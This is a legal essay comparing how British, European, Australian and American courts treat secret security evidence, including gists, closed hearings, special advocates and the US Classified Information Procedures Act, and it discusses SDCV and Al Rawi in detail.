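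The court was less consistent about how closely national judges had checked the secret evidence. In Regner's case, it admitted it could not tell how thorough the Czech judges had been, and accepted that they could hardly explain this without revealing secrets. In the students' case, it counted the lack of such information against Romania. The Romanian procedure was much worse in other ways, so both results are defensible, but a state cannot easily tell from them how much its judges must explain.

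The European Court of Human Rights did not treat *Regner* as permission to withhold everything in disputes of that kind. In *Aydoğan and Dara Radyo Televizyon Yayıncılık Anonim Şirketi v. Turkey*, it criticised a Turkish court for giving a judgment that did not assess the merits and relied on documents the applicants had not seen even in summary.

### A bank, a damages claim and family cases

In October 2009 the Treasury banned the entire British financial sector from doing business with Bank Mellat, one of Iran's largest commercial banks. It said the bank had supported Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The bank denied this and said the ban had devastated its business, partly because other countries had taken similar action. In 2010 the Court of Appeal, in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, held that the bank was entitled to the same standard of disclosure as a person under a control order.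 The Treasury had to give it enough information "not merely to deny, but actually to refute", as far as possible, the essential allegations.

The High Court's *Mellat v HM Treasury* (2017) shows how a judge applies this standard to particular documents. By then the bank was also challenging two later orders, which covered all Iranian banks. Mr Justice Holroyde first asked whether disclosing the material would harm the public interest. If not, the Treasury had to disclose it in the usual way. If so, he considered whether the Treasury could provide a summary that avoided the harm. He then asked whether the bank knew enough to answer the specific allegations. If it did not, the Treasury might have to disclose more, make concessions or stop relying on some of the allegations.

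How much the Treasury had to disclose depended on how it was using each document. If a secret document was the only basis for an allegation, the bank might be unable to answer the allegation without knowing more about the document. If the document only added an example to an allegation the bank already understood, it could more easily stay secret. The judge let the Treasury withhold some of the material and ordered it to disclose information from the rest. An earlier ruling in the same litigation had established that "detail must be met with detail" and that the Treasury could not avoid disclosure by arguing that disclosure would make no difference to the outcome.

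A man known as CF was entitled to much less. In *CF v The Ministry of Defence & Ors* (2014), a High Court case, he sued the government over his detention in Somaliland and alleged that British authorities were complicit in torture. The government denied wrongdoing in general terms but would not respond to most of his specific allegations, even his claim that BBC Somalia had reported British involvement. CF asked the government to admit, deny or decline to admit each allegation and to summarise its own case.

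Mr Justice Irwin held that there was "no irreducible minimum of disclosure" in a case that did not directly affect liberty. He wanted to avoid injustice to either side, including making the state settle a claim that might be false. After reading the closed material, he decided he could not release any meaningful part of it without exposing the rest. He thought the trial could still be fair because CF had given a full account of what had happened to him, so the special advocates knew what to put to the government's witnesses.

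That safeguard has real value, since CF was present at the disputed events, whereas AF never learned which events mattered. But a gist might still have helped CF remember something useful. For example, if the government's secret case were that local police had arrested him for their own reasons, he might recall an officer's remark that had seemed unimportant at the time. The judge accepted that CF might add more detail if he knew the government's case, and proposed to deal with this through questions during the proceedings and by taking care when drawing inferences from any gaps.

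In family cases, disclosure has varied even when the stakes were similar. Tyzack's *Closed material procedures in English family law* describes a case in which a father wanted contact with his child, and police had secret information that he had allegedly paid for the mother's murder. Special advocates challenged the secrecy, and the judge estimated that about 90% of the material was then disclosed. In another case, a 16-year-old girl had accused her parents of abuse. The judge decided without a special advocate's help that the parents could see none of the police evidence, even in summary, and appointed an advocate only for the rest of the case. Tyzack asks whether an earlier appointment might have led to some disclosure.

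A third family case shows why a gist that states the allegation is sometimes not enough. A vulnerable young woman had accused the father of a 10-year-old girl of sexual abuse, and the local authority wanted to keep her account confidential. Baroness Hale, giving the Supreme Court's judgment, said that nobody could effectively challenge such an allegation without knowing where, when and how the abuse had allegedly happened. The court ordered disclosure because it did not think the young woman's privacy, though important, justified such serious unfairness to the family.

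### Whether the stakes explain the results

In *A core irreducible minimum*, Hooper studied how courts have applied the ruling in AF's case to other kinds of proceedings. She argues that the courts have been inconsistent, and that people in the most serious circumstances often do not get the extra protection.

Differences in the stakes explain some of the results. PILA's *ECtHR upholds lawfulness of secret hearings in anti terror investigations* (2015) describes the case of three Pakistani students whom British police held for 13 days without charge. A court had privately heard part of the case for detaining them, and the European Court of Human Rights found this acceptable. They were held for days rather than years, so a scale based on the stakes can treat them differently from the men detained after 2001.

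The stakes cannot explain why the bank had a right to the minimum and CF did not. The courts applied the full minimum to the bank's challenge even though the two later orders against Iranian banks had ended more than four years before the 2017 ruling. The end of CF's detention therefore does not set his case apart, even if it meant that a mistaken judgment would deprive him only of compensation and an official finding about what the state had done. If anything, an allegation of torture seems more serious than the bank's complaint.

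A better explanation is that the Treasury had imposed restrictions on the bank, while CF was seeking damages from the government. Lord Mance had relied on a similar distinction in Tariq's case. This distinction fits the idea that a government should be able to defend itself, but it does not explain the immigration cases. In one case described by the European Court of Human Rights, Britain excluded a man who had lived there continuously for seven and a half years, and the British immigration tribunal rejected his argument that his right to private life entitled him to at least some disclosure. ZZ, whom Britain had also excluded on security grounds, was entitled to the essence of the reasons because he could rely on EU law. Both men were losing the right to return to a country where they had lived for years, but what they were entitled to know depended on which law they could rely on.

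Hooper's criticism therefore seems largely justified, but it does not show that a sliding scale is wrong. Supporters of the scale can reply that British courts have too often sorted cases by type instead of looking at what each person stood to lose. A line between liberty and everything else puts a man excluded from his home of many years in the same group as someone with a small claim for damages, while a scale can distinguish between them. A scale also makes results harder to predict, as Lord Dyson acknowledged, but he did not think this uncertainty justified "hard and fast rules".

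A scale is fairer than a line of that kind, as long as courts apply it properly. Lord Dyson said that the right to a fair hearing required as much disclosure as possible, even where there was no fixed minimum. On that principle, low stakes can excuse a government only from a disclosure that would do harm. If the five dissenters in Regner's case were right that a general description of the suspected misconduct would have revealed nothing sensitive, he was entitled to one even under a sliding scale.

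## The view that an independent judge is enough without a summary

A sliding scale can leave a person with no summary, as happened to Regner, but only after a court has considered the circumstances. Some legislators and judges would instead decide in advance that officials may withhold everything, provided that an independent judge reads it.

The argument begins with secrets that nobody can safely summarise. Lord Brown imagined one in Tariq's case, where any detail could have identified the relative who had provided the information. Mr Justice Hope, who led an Australian royal commission on intelligence and security, wanted people to learn as much as the national interest allowed, but concluded in 1977 that in some cases officials could tell them nothing.

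If the fixed minimum summary would expose a source, the state must stop relying on the evidence, even if a judge has read it and found it convincing. A government might then have to let a dangerous man stay in the country to protect the informer who identified him.

Informers also need to know, before they talk, whether their information will stay secret. If a judge may later decide that fairness requires a summary, an intelligence officer can promise only that a court will probably keep the secret. A flat ban on disclosure lets the officer make a firmer promise. This argument helped to persuade the majority in *SDCV v Director-General of Security* (2022), a High Court of Australia decision that contains a full defence of relying on the judge alone.

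### An Australian visa

The man the courts call SDCV is a Lebanese citizen who married an Australian in 2010 and received a residence visa two years later. Several of his relatives had connections with Islamic State, and some went to prison for attempted terrorism offences in Australia. ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, investigated whether he had taken part in those offences but did not find that he had. In August 2018 it still assessed him as a risk to security, and the Minister for Home Affairs cancelled his visa.

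SDCV first received a statement of the grounds with passages missing, and later a fuller one. In the fuller statement, ASIO alleged that he had obtained a covert phone to talk to his brother in Syria over an encrypted app, and had also used it to contact a relative who was an Islamic State leader. He told ASIO that he had disposed of the phone because he feared that using it might have been illegal. ASIO thought his answers about the phone were inaccurate, and took this as a sign that the conversations were likely to be of security concern. It also alleged that he supported Islamic State, which he denied.

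He therefore knew much more than MB did, and perhaps enough about the phone to satisfy the British test. But three members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the whole assessment, wrote that they could not tell from the open evidence whether the assessment was justified. They found it justified on the closed evidence, and gave their reasons in a document he could not read.

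SDCV appealed to the Federal Court, where he could argue only that the tribunal had made a legal error, such as reaching a conclusion that the evidence could not support. Under section 46 of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act, the tribunal had to send the judges every relevant document, including the closed material. ASIO had to give the tribunal all the relevant information, including anything in SDCV's favour, so the judges had that too. If a minister had certified that disclosure would prejudice security, defence or international relations, the judges had to do "all things necessary" to keep the material from anyone outside the court. They could consider disclosing it only if the minister had given some other reason for secrecy. The judges read the closed material and rejected his appeal.

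In the High Court, SDCV argued that the constitution does not allow Parliament to make a court act unfairly, and that fairness required a gist, a special advocate or both. The court rejected his argument by four votes to three.

### The majority's reasons

Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Keane and Gleeson, who wrote the main judgment, held that no minimum of fairness applies to every kind of case. They asked whether the procedure as a whole had caused SDCV "practical injustice", and decided that section 46 had helped him as well as restricted him. He could have applied for ordinary judicial review instead, but public interest immunity would probably have kept the closed material from the judges too, whereas the appeal allowed them to read it. The three judges did not think he could complain of a known restriction on the appeal he had chosen.

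The comparison with immunity is sound but limited. Immunity tends to hurt whichever side has to prove something. When a Home Secretary must justify a control order, leaving out the secret evidence may defeat the order. But a person challenging a visa cancellation must show that officials made a mistake, which is very hard if neither he nor the judges can see what the officials relied on. SDCV was probably better off with judges who had read the file, but that does not explain why they could not also have given him a gist when one was safe.

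The three judges also reasoned that his right to the visa had always been limited, because the law let officials cancel it on grounds he might never see, and he did not challenge that part of the law. In their view, the Federal Court had therefore withheld only what he had no right to know. Justices Gordon and Edelman, who dissented, thought his legal status was irrelevant because a court owes citizens and visa holders the same standard of justice.

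Only three of the seven judges upheld the law on a strict reading. Justice Steward supplied the fourth vote, but his reasons support the view less than the result suggests. He thought the Federal Court could still help someone in SDCV's position. It could order ASIO's head to supply a gist that stopped short of the certified material, appoint a special advocate, or refuse to admit the documents unless that person's own lawyers could read them in confidence. If the law had prevented all of this, he wrote, he might well have found it invalid. He accepted that in some cases none of these measures would be possible, but still thought the law valid because the procedure was "better than nothing".

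### The dissents

Justice Gageler replied that an unfair procedure does not become fair because the alternative is worse. He objected mainly to the law's requirement that the judges withhold certified material, however much it mattered to the appeal and however little harm disclosure would do. He argued that a court that can be trusted to receive national security evidence can also be trusted to weigh national security against fairness.

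This argument is difficult for anyone who believes an independent judge is enough, because that belief depends on confidence in judges. The best reply is that informers need certainty before they agree to talk, but the Australian ban covered far more than informers. Justice Edelman pointed out that it applied even to a minor aspect of international relations.

Edelman said it could never be fair for a court to uphold such a decision when the person had learned neither the allegations nor the reasons and had nobody to speak for him. He accepted that courts must sometimes act unfairly, but only when a strong public interest requires it and only as far as necessary. In his view, section 46 failed this test because judges could neither weigh the person's interests nor appoint a special advocate.

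The dissenters, none of whom thought that everyone must always receive a gist, disagreed with the main judgment about whether Parliament could stop judges from providing one when fairness called for it. The dissenters have the better argument. Secrets that nobody can summarise are a reason to let a judge sometimes proceed without a summary, but they do not justify a ban that also covers secrets officials could summarise safely.

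But a fixed minimum that applied only in the Federal Court would have done SDCV little good. The government's lawyer described an "endless loop", in which the judges ignore the closed evidence, allow the appeal and send the case back to the tribunal, which reads the same evidence and reaches the same decision. The minimum would have helped him only if it also applied to the tribunal, and he had not asked for that.

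### Other Australian cases

In some earlier Australian cases, the excluded side had more protection. In *Condon v Pompano* (2013), the High Court unanimously upheld a Queensland law that let a court use secret police intelligence to declare an organisation criminal. Under that law, judges could weigh unfairness before agreeing to keep the intelligence secret, and the police had to tell the organisation what they alleged, though not how they would prove it.

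In *HT v The Queen* (2019), the prosecution appealed against a police informer's sentence. The appeal judges read confidential evidence about the help she had given the police, but neither she nor her lawyers could see it. The High Court of Australia found this unfair. The majority in SDCV's case did not apply that decision because it concerned criminal proceedings in which no law had required the secrecy.

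In *Graham v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the High Court of Australia struck down part of a law that would have let a minister withhold information even from the judges reviewing his decision. Parliament may still sometimes keep the evidence from the person affected.

A telecommunications company tried to reopen the question in the High Court of Australia in *MJZP v Director-General of Security & Anor* (2025). It argued that section 46 departed from ordinary fairness more than was reasonably necessary to protect the public interest. Gageler, dissenting in 2022, had written that there was much to be said for such a test, but that SDCV had not asked for it. All three of the 2022 dissenters were among the seven judges who heard the company's case, and Gageler was by then Chief Justice.

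The court nevertheless unanimously refused to reconsider its 2022 decision. It held that the substance of the complaint was not new and that only the court's membership had changed since then. The 2022 ruling therefore stands, but the 2025 decision adds little support for the view that an independent judge is enough without a summary, because the judges declined to examine the question again.

### American judges and classified files

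In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process usually requires courts to weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much it would burden the government. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about disability benefits. When the evidence is classified, the test has often led to a judge reading it alone.

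In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), two Saudi pilots who lived abroad lost their American pilot certificates after security officials judged them a threat. They learned little beyond that conclusion. The federal appeals court in Washington read the classified file without showing it to them, found enough evidence in it and upheld the decision. The court thought the need to stop pilots from using aircraft for terrorism far outweighed the men's interest in their certificates.

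The same court had already dealt with the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group that the State Department listed as a terrorist organisation, and the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which the department treated as the same group under another name. In 2001 it held that the department should normally show them the unclassified evidence before listing them, and let them reply in writing. They had no right to see the classified evidence. In a 1999 case, the judges had acknowledged that they could check whether the reports in the file supported the Secretary of State's conclusion, but could not judge whether the reports were true.

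In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set a limit on withholding evidence when it held that Ralls should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted airspace that the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviewed the purchase, and in 2012 President Obama ordered the company to sell.

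Under *Ralls*, American officials cannot withhold unclassified evidence on national security grounds. But *Ralls* does not require them to summarise the classified evidence, so a company may learn almost nothing if nearly the whole file is classified. In SDCV's case, Gageler noted that the Washington court also appears to accept that a judge who has read a classified file alone may find he cannot do his job unless the person's lawyer sees some of it too.

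### Why a complete file can mislead

Even a careful judge with a complete file can go wrong, because one side has decided how to present the evidence and nobody has challenged it. In *Al Rawi*, the British damages case, Lord Kerr rejected the assumption that a judge who sees everything is bound to be in a better position to reach a fair result. He wrote that unchallenged evidence "may positively mislead".

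Suppose SDCV's closed file contained a message in which his brother asked for "the medicine", and an analyst took this as code for money. The judge could ask the analyst how sure she was, but only the family would know that the brother's daughter was ill that month. ASIO's duty to hand over favourable information would not help, because ASIO would regard the message as evidence against SDCV.

The judge could allow for this by giving all the closed evidence less weight, but Gageler thought this was part of the problem. A judge who does not know which items would have been discredited if challenged can only guess how much less weight to give, and may give too little to a true report and too much to the misread message. The judge also cannot safely assume that a reply would have made no difference.

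The objection has less force when the judge is looking only for legal errors. Steward observed that the excluded person's knowledge of the facts often matters little in such appeals. But this also limits the protection the judge can offer. The Federal Court mainly had to decide whether the evidence could support the tribunal's conclusion, so a conclusion based on a misread message could still stand.

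Secrecy may also make evidence look better than it is. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) describes three experiments about American foreign policy that tested this. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when they recommended a course of action. In the second, they rated documents that seemed to come from the State Department and the National Security Council as higher in quality when the documents were secret. In the third, they thought more highly of a National Security Council document when the researchers presented it as secret, and judged other people's decisions more favourably when those decisions rested on secret information.

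The experiments did not test judges, and reading a document for a study is very different from conducting a hearing, where a judge can question the officials who rely on it. Judges who read intelligence regularly may also become less impressed by it. The results give reason to suspect that judges overrate secret evidence, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether it changes decisions. If judges do overrate it, this could do particular harm in security cases. Hope expected that a security tribunal would have to accept hearsay (a witness repeating what somebody else said), which ordinary courts distrust because they cannot question the original speaker.

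## The view that evidence which cannot be shown should not be used

If judges tend to overrate secret evidence, the simplest protection is to bar them from basing decisions on it. Supporters of this view, the strictest one, accept that governments may keep real secrets, as long as courts do not rely on them.

The best argument for this view is that a trial is meant to test evidence. A witness's account is worth believing because the other side has had a chance to attack it and has failed. Without that chance, the argument goes, a hearing is not really a trial, however conscientious the judge.

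A summary leaves this problem unsolved and may make the hearing look fairer than it was. Suppose the man accused of attending a training camp in June 2001 learns the dates from the summary and produces payslips showing that he was at work. In the closed hearing, a witness tells the judge that a colleague signed in for him. The man could answer this by naming three people who ate lunch with him that month, but he never hears about the colleague. The judgment will record that he knew the allegation and answered it, although he had no chance to answer the evidence that decided the case against him.

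Supporters of the strict view can accept a summary if it replaces the secret evidence for everyone, including whoever decides the case, because then nobody relies on anything the affected person cannot see.

### Former detainees and the security services

British judges came closest to this view in *Al Rawi*. The claimants, some of them former prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, alleged that the Security Service and other British bodies had been complicit in their detention and mistreatment. The government denied liability and put part of its defence in a closed document. It estimated that up to 250,000 documents might be relevant. Ministers might have to consider claiming immunity for 140,000 of them, which could take three years, so the government asked for a closed material procedure instead. The parties settled before the appeal reached the UK Supreme Court, but the judges decided the legal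 question anyway.

Jonathan Crow, the government's barrister, argued that immunity could itself make a trial unfair because it removes relevant evidence. This makes a wrong result more likely, and may leave a government with no defence if its case depends on secrets. He asked the court to accept only that judges could order closed hearings in exceptional cases.

Lord Dyson replied that judges had no power to take away a party's right to know and answer the other side's case. He relied on a 2008 decision in which the House of Lords refused to let prosecution witnesses testify anonymously. The government had warned that frightened witnesses would stay silent and dangerous criminals would go free. The judges still held that only Parliament could change the rule, and Parliament legislated within days.

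Lord Dyson also thought that even a power reserved for exceptional cases would favour the side that held the secrets. The government would know whether its closed documents helped it and could ask for a closed hearing when they did, while the claimants would have to guess what the documents showed. Closed hearings would not save much work either, because, as Lord Clarke pointed out, officials would still have to go through the documents to decide which to withhold.

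Lord Kerr added that immunity gives a government that wants to win a reason to disclose as much as it can, because it cannot use what it withholds. He called this a "healthy dilemma". In a closed procedure, the judge sees all the material anyway, so the government is tempted to claim that everything is secret. This argument is particularly strong because it holds even if every judge is excellent.

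The decision supports the strict view less than its language suggests, however, because Lord Dyson left Parliament free to introduce closed hearings.

### Lord Kerr's dissent in Tariq's case

On the same day, Lord Kerr dissented when the UK Supreme Court held that Kashif Tariq, the suspended immigration officer, had no automatic right to a gist. He began with the tribunal's reasons for excluding Tariq from part of the hearing. In February 2008 the tribunal sent a draft of those reasons to the minister, as the rules required. The minister, or more probably an official acting for him, removed a passage about the risk that Tariq would inadvertently reveal sensitive information to people he knew. Yet the Home Office had already told Tariq in 2006 that it was worried about his vulnerability.

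The minister's side also deleted a paragraph that summarised an argument the Home Office had made in front of Tariq's representative. Tariq received the edited reasons eight months after the tribunal had drafted them. The deleted passages were disclosed later, probably because the special advocate pressed for them. Lord Mance took this as a sign that special advocates are useful. Lord Kerr found it "profoundly troubling" that anyone had to fight for material that officials should never have withheld.

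He then considered the objection that the Home Office would have to pay Tariq if it could not use its evidence. He thought the majority had let this awkward consequence alter the principle. If a trial could not be fair, the court could refuse to hold it. That would at least treat both sides alike, whereas in a closed hearing one side has "exclusive access" to the judge. But Tariq might have preferred a closed hearing to no trial.

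But Lord Kerr did not hold the strictest view himself. He accepted that legislation could provide for closed hearings, and that a summary could be enough if it allowed the person to challenge the case effectively. He wanted the fixed minimum to apply to every kind of case, observing that losing a livelihood may be just as devastating as having one's assets frozen.

### Parliament's answer

In October 2011, three months after *Al Rawi*, the government proposed closed hearings for civil cases. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), a review by Sir Duncan Ouseley, explains the reasoning behind what became the Justice and Security Act 2013.

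Ministers had a duty to claim immunity for national security material, and could not waive that immunity to improve their chances of winning a case. They feared that they would have to settle false claims and that some of the money would be spent on terrorism. The public might also take a settlement as an admission of guilt, which would damage the intelligence services' reputation and their staff's morale. Kenneth Clarke, the minister in charge of the bill, said it would close "a damaging gap in the rule of law". The government said the choice was between "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all".

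That description was exaggerated. Lord Dyson had noted that the lawyers in *Al Rawi* could point to only one case in which secrecy had prevented a trial altogether. Lord Kerr had complained that the government offered no evidence that the existing rules were producing unfair results on a massive scale. Ouseley describes the choice more carefully, as one between two imperfect kinds of justice.

The settlement in *Al Rawi* does not show who was right. The government paid without admitting liability, and it might have done so because it had no good defence or because it had a good one it could not use. A closed trial would have produced a ruling, but the Court of Appeal had warned that if the government won largely in private, the result might be a "pyrrhic victory", since the public would have little reason to believe the ruling.

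Since June 2013, the High Court and the courts above it have been able to use closed procedures in ordinary civil cases. The fairness of those hearings depends heavily on the special advocates. Parliament did not extend these procedures to criminal trials, where the prosecution must still disclose secret material that the defence needs or abandon the case.

### The American rule for criminal trials

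The US Congress' *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) deals with the same problem in more detail. It mainly concerns classified information that would help the defence. A former intelligence officer on trial for leaking a file, for example, may want to show the jury other secret documents. According to the US Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*, prosecutors must protect classified information whichever side wants to use it. The Act sets out what happens when the defendant does:

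1. Before the trial, the defendant notifies the prosecution and the court in writing of any classified information the defence expects to reveal. If the defendant fails to do this, the judge may keep the information out.
2. The prosecution can ask for a hearing on whether the information is relevant and admissible. The hearing takes place in private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one might reveal secrets. The judge must give written reasons for the ruling on each item.
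3. If the judge rules that the defendant may use an item, the prosecution can propose a substitute. This is either a summary of the item or a statement admitting the facts that it would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original.
4. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can formally object to disclosure. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal the item.
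5. In return, the judge must dismiss the charges, unless dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. In that event the judge chooses another remedy, such as dropping some of the charges, deciding the disputed issue against the government or excluding a witness's testimony.
6. The government can appeal before any of these orders takes effect. If it loses, it can still withdraw its objection and let the defendant use the item.

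Suppose the former officer says that her supervisor approved the leak, and a classified message from an overseas office confirms this. The prosecution offers a summary stating that a superior "was aware of her contact with the press". The judge should reject it, because knowing about the contact is different from approving the leak. A summary stating that her direct supervisor authorised her on 3 March to give the journalist the file would probably pass, even if it left out the office's location and the sender's name.

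Once the judge accepts a summary, it replaces the message at the trial, so the jury does not decide the case on a fuller version that the defendant cannot see. The Act also deals with the problem of the payslips. When a judge lets a defendant use classified information, the government must normally hand over whatever it plans to use in rebuttal.

The Act gives prosecutors a strong reason to write a generous summary, because they can lose the case if it is thin. In a closed hearing, the government has a reason to write a thin one, because it can rely on the full evidence whatever the summary contains, and a thinner summary is harder for the other side to answer. The fixed minimum in British control order cases only partly corrects this. Once the person knows enough to give effective instructions, the government gains nothing in court by disclosing more, and the judge can still rely on the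 rest in secret.

The American test works best when the defendant already knows the secret, as a former intelligence officer often does, because she can tell the judge what the summary leaves out. If she has never seen a classified document that the prosecution would normally have to give her before trial, the government can ask the judge in private for permission to delete passages or provide a summary. For this stage, the Act requires only "a sufficient showing" and does not mention the stricter test. The judge must again guess what the defendant would have made of the missing parts.

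Some crimes also go unpunished under the Act, because the government may decide not to prosecute if a trial could reveal too much. The Justice Department must record its reasons in writing whenever it drops a case on this ground, and the Attorney General must report such decisions to congressional committees twice a year.

### TikTok and the classified evidence

The Act does not cover civil cases, and in January 2025 the US Supreme Court had to decide how to treat secret evidence in one. Congress had passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their right to free speech. The government defended the law partly with classified evidence that the challengers and their lawyers could not see.

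At the hearing on 10 January, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that the government had given the other side's lawyers no way to review this evidence. SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case* reports that he pointed out that American allies often let such lawyers see secret material. A week later, the justices upheld the law without dissent in the US Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), and stated in a footnote that they had relied only on the public record.

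Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion. He wrote that attempts to bring secret evidence into court raise "obvious constitutional concerns", and quoted a 1959 decision under which the government must usually disclose its evidence so that the person affected can show it is untrue. But he thought there might be a way to use classified evidence and still give people a similar opportunity to respond, and suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts federal court rules should consider it.

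The government won without its secret evidence, so leaving it out did the state no harm in this case. The public evidence about how much data TikTok collects was strong, and the company did not seriously dispute it, but it did dispute how likely China was to demand the data. On that question, the US Supreme Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment, which officials may have based partly on classified information. A court that refuses to look at secret evidence can therefore still be influenced by it, if the court defers to people who have seen it.

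### When leaving evidence out helps the side that holds it

In *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), a police informer sued the police for money he said they owed him for information and other help. They denied that they had agreed to pay or that his help had led to any arrests. The Court of Appeal threw out his claim because deciding it would have meant examining sensitive police information, so the police did not have to pay even if they owed him the money. Lord Justice Laws reasoned that a case that could be tried fairly only if the police gave in "cannot, in truth, be justly tried at all".

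According to the Ministry of Justice review, the government recognised when arguing for the 2013 Act that immunity could also hide disgraceful behaviour from everyone representing a claimant. In a closed hearing, a special advocate could at least find the evidence and use it. A ban on relying on secret evidence would similarly fail against an AI developer that withheld evidence of danger, because the developer would lose nothing by leaving it out.

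One answer is to make the party that keeps the secret bear the consequences, as the American Act does when a judge decides an issue against the government. This works well in prosecutions, which the state chooses to bring and can drop. In a damages claim, the government would again complain that it was paying people who deserve nothing. The approach would also do little for claimants who have no idea what the government is hiding.

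Judges can also reduce how much evidence they leave out. In *Al Rawi*, Lord Clarke mentioned extracts, summaries, numbered copies, and arrangements for a claimant's lawyers to read documents at a fixed location. A special advocate can help the judge decide which claims to immunity are justified. Even Lord Dyson did not object to this, because neither side could then rely on whatever remained secret.

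Some claims would still be impossible to try. Lord Mance, with Baroness Hale's support, would have let the claimant in such a case choose a closed hearing if the claim would otherwise be thrown out. Lord Kerr doubted that consent given under such a threat meant much. Lord Brown objected that open justice also belongs to the public, so the parties cannot agree to give it up. But the public learns even less when a court throws a claim out, and the strict rule exists largely to protect people in the claimant's position. Lord Mance's exception therefore seems justified, as long as judges stop governments from pushing claimants into closed hearings by exaggerating how many cases are impossible to try.

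## Whether a cleared representative can make up for a thin summary

Lord Mance's exception would send some claimants into closed hearings, where they would depend on a special advocate, as almost everyone who receives a thin summary in such a hearing already does. Lord Hoffmann believed that a judge and an advocate could protect these people well enough, but the judges who applied the fixed minimum in AF's case held that the advocate must also be able to get useful information from the excluded person. Britain has used special advocates for nearly thirty years, and several have written about what they can and cannot do.

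### Where special advocates came from

Britain introduced special advocates because of *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996). The government had detained Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, since August 1990 and wanted to deport him to India as a threat to national security. British courts could not properly examine the security case against him, so a panel of three advisers considered it instead. Chahal had no lawyer before the panel and learned only the outline of the case. The Home Secretary could ignore the panel's advice, which Chahal never saw. The European Court of Human Rights found these protections inadequate. It accepted that intelligence might have to stay secret but pointed to Canada, where it believed a security-cleared lawyer took the excluded person's place in court and cross-examined the witnesses.

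The court had confused two Canadian bodies. The cleared lawyers worked for the Security Intelligence Review Committee, a watchdog that heard some deportation cases, not for the Federal Court. They could ask the person more questions after reading the secret file, as long as they revealed nothing secret. When the British Parliament created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission in 1997, it copied the use of cleared lawyers but not this freedom.

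Some of the first people whom special advocates represented did not want to deal with them. Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office*, explains that the Law Officers, who appoint special advocates, were also the chief legal advisers to the ministers detaining terrorist suspects after 2001. In 2005 a House of Commons committee recommended letting the excluded person choose an advocate from a list of cleared lawyers, and the government agreed. A Special Advocates' Support Office followed in 2006. Its staff work for the Government Legal Department, which also represents ministers in these cases, but they are supposed to act independently of it.

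### From appointment to the closed hearing

In an ordinary civil case, a minister who wants a closed procedure must notify the Attorney General, who can then appoint a special advocate. The excluded person almost always chooses who it will be. First, however, the government carries out a "taint check" to see whether the advocate has learned anything in earlier secret cases that might slip out in conversation with the new client. ("Client" is a loose term here, since special advocates do not take instructions.)

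The advocate can talk freely with the person and the person's own lawyers only until the closed material arrives. A careful advocate will ask about travel, friends, money and enemies without knowing which of these will matter. An advocate meeting the man accused of attending a training camp in June 2001 would probably ask where he was that year, but might not think to ask whether anyone ever stole his passport.

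Support office staff deliver the closed files to a safe in the advocate's chambers (barristers' shared offices), where the advocate also keeps a secure computer for notes. Once the advocate has seen any of the material, they need permission to communicate about the case. The person's lawyers can still write to the advocate, who may acknowledge the letter without permission.

Martin Chamberlain, the judge in al-Libi's case, was once a special advocate, a job Lord Bingham compared to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". In a 2012 article quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023), Chamberlain gave an example of the bar's effect. If the state alleged that his client had met a terrorist, he could not ask the client whether he was there, so neither Chamberlain nor the court would learn of any alibi.

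The advocate may get permission to communicate with the excluded person, but the process is awkward. Under an informal arrangement from 2016, the government's lawyers can approve a message without involving the court, but officials still have to check it for secrets. The government would therefore usually see a question about a passport first, and might learn from it which part of its case the advocate thought was weak.

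The advocate next argues for more disclosure, on the grounds that some of the material is not really secret or can be safely summarised. Anything disclosed as a result goes to the excluded person, who can then answer it. The Law Gazette reports a recent example involving Fahad Ansari, a solicitor whose work phone police had seized and searched. His special advocate argued that he should see some of the closed material, and the police opposed this.

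Finally, the advocate argues the case itself in the closed hearing. The advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses and suggest innocent explanations for the evidence, but may not know whether any of those explanations is true.

### When the advocate also gets a summary

Officials sometimes want to show even the advocate only a summary. The High Court considered this in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (Leveson, 2015). The Home Office had refused British citizenship to five people and excluded a sixth, Habib Ignaoua, from the country. It told some of them that they associated with people connected to extremism, and said it could not safely explain further. In each case, an official had written a report on the secret evidence for the decision-maker.

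The Home Secretary argued that the special advocates needed to see only this report because the commission was reviewing whether the decision was rational, not deciding the facts again. The Home Secretary added that the government's "duty of candour" already required it to reveal anything that undermined its case. The commission disagreed and ordered disclosure of all the relevant material available to the report's author.

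Sir Brian Leveson rejected both positions. He accepted that a report might be incomplete or misleading, and that nobody could tell without seeing the underlying material. The people affected could not point out the mistakes, and special advocates could not fully take their place. But he thought an order covering everything available to the report's author could force officials to search every possible source of information. He therefore required the government to disclose the material the author had used to establish the facts or reach the conclusions, as well as anything the duty of candour covered.

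This is a sensible compromise, because an advocate who sees the sources can notice that an "associate" was only a neighbour, or that three reports rely on the same informer. But it does not help much with evidence the author overlooked. The commission's rules require the Home Secretary to search for helpful material in appeals, but not in reviews like these. The duty of candour fills some of this gap, but only if officials recognise that a document helps the other side.

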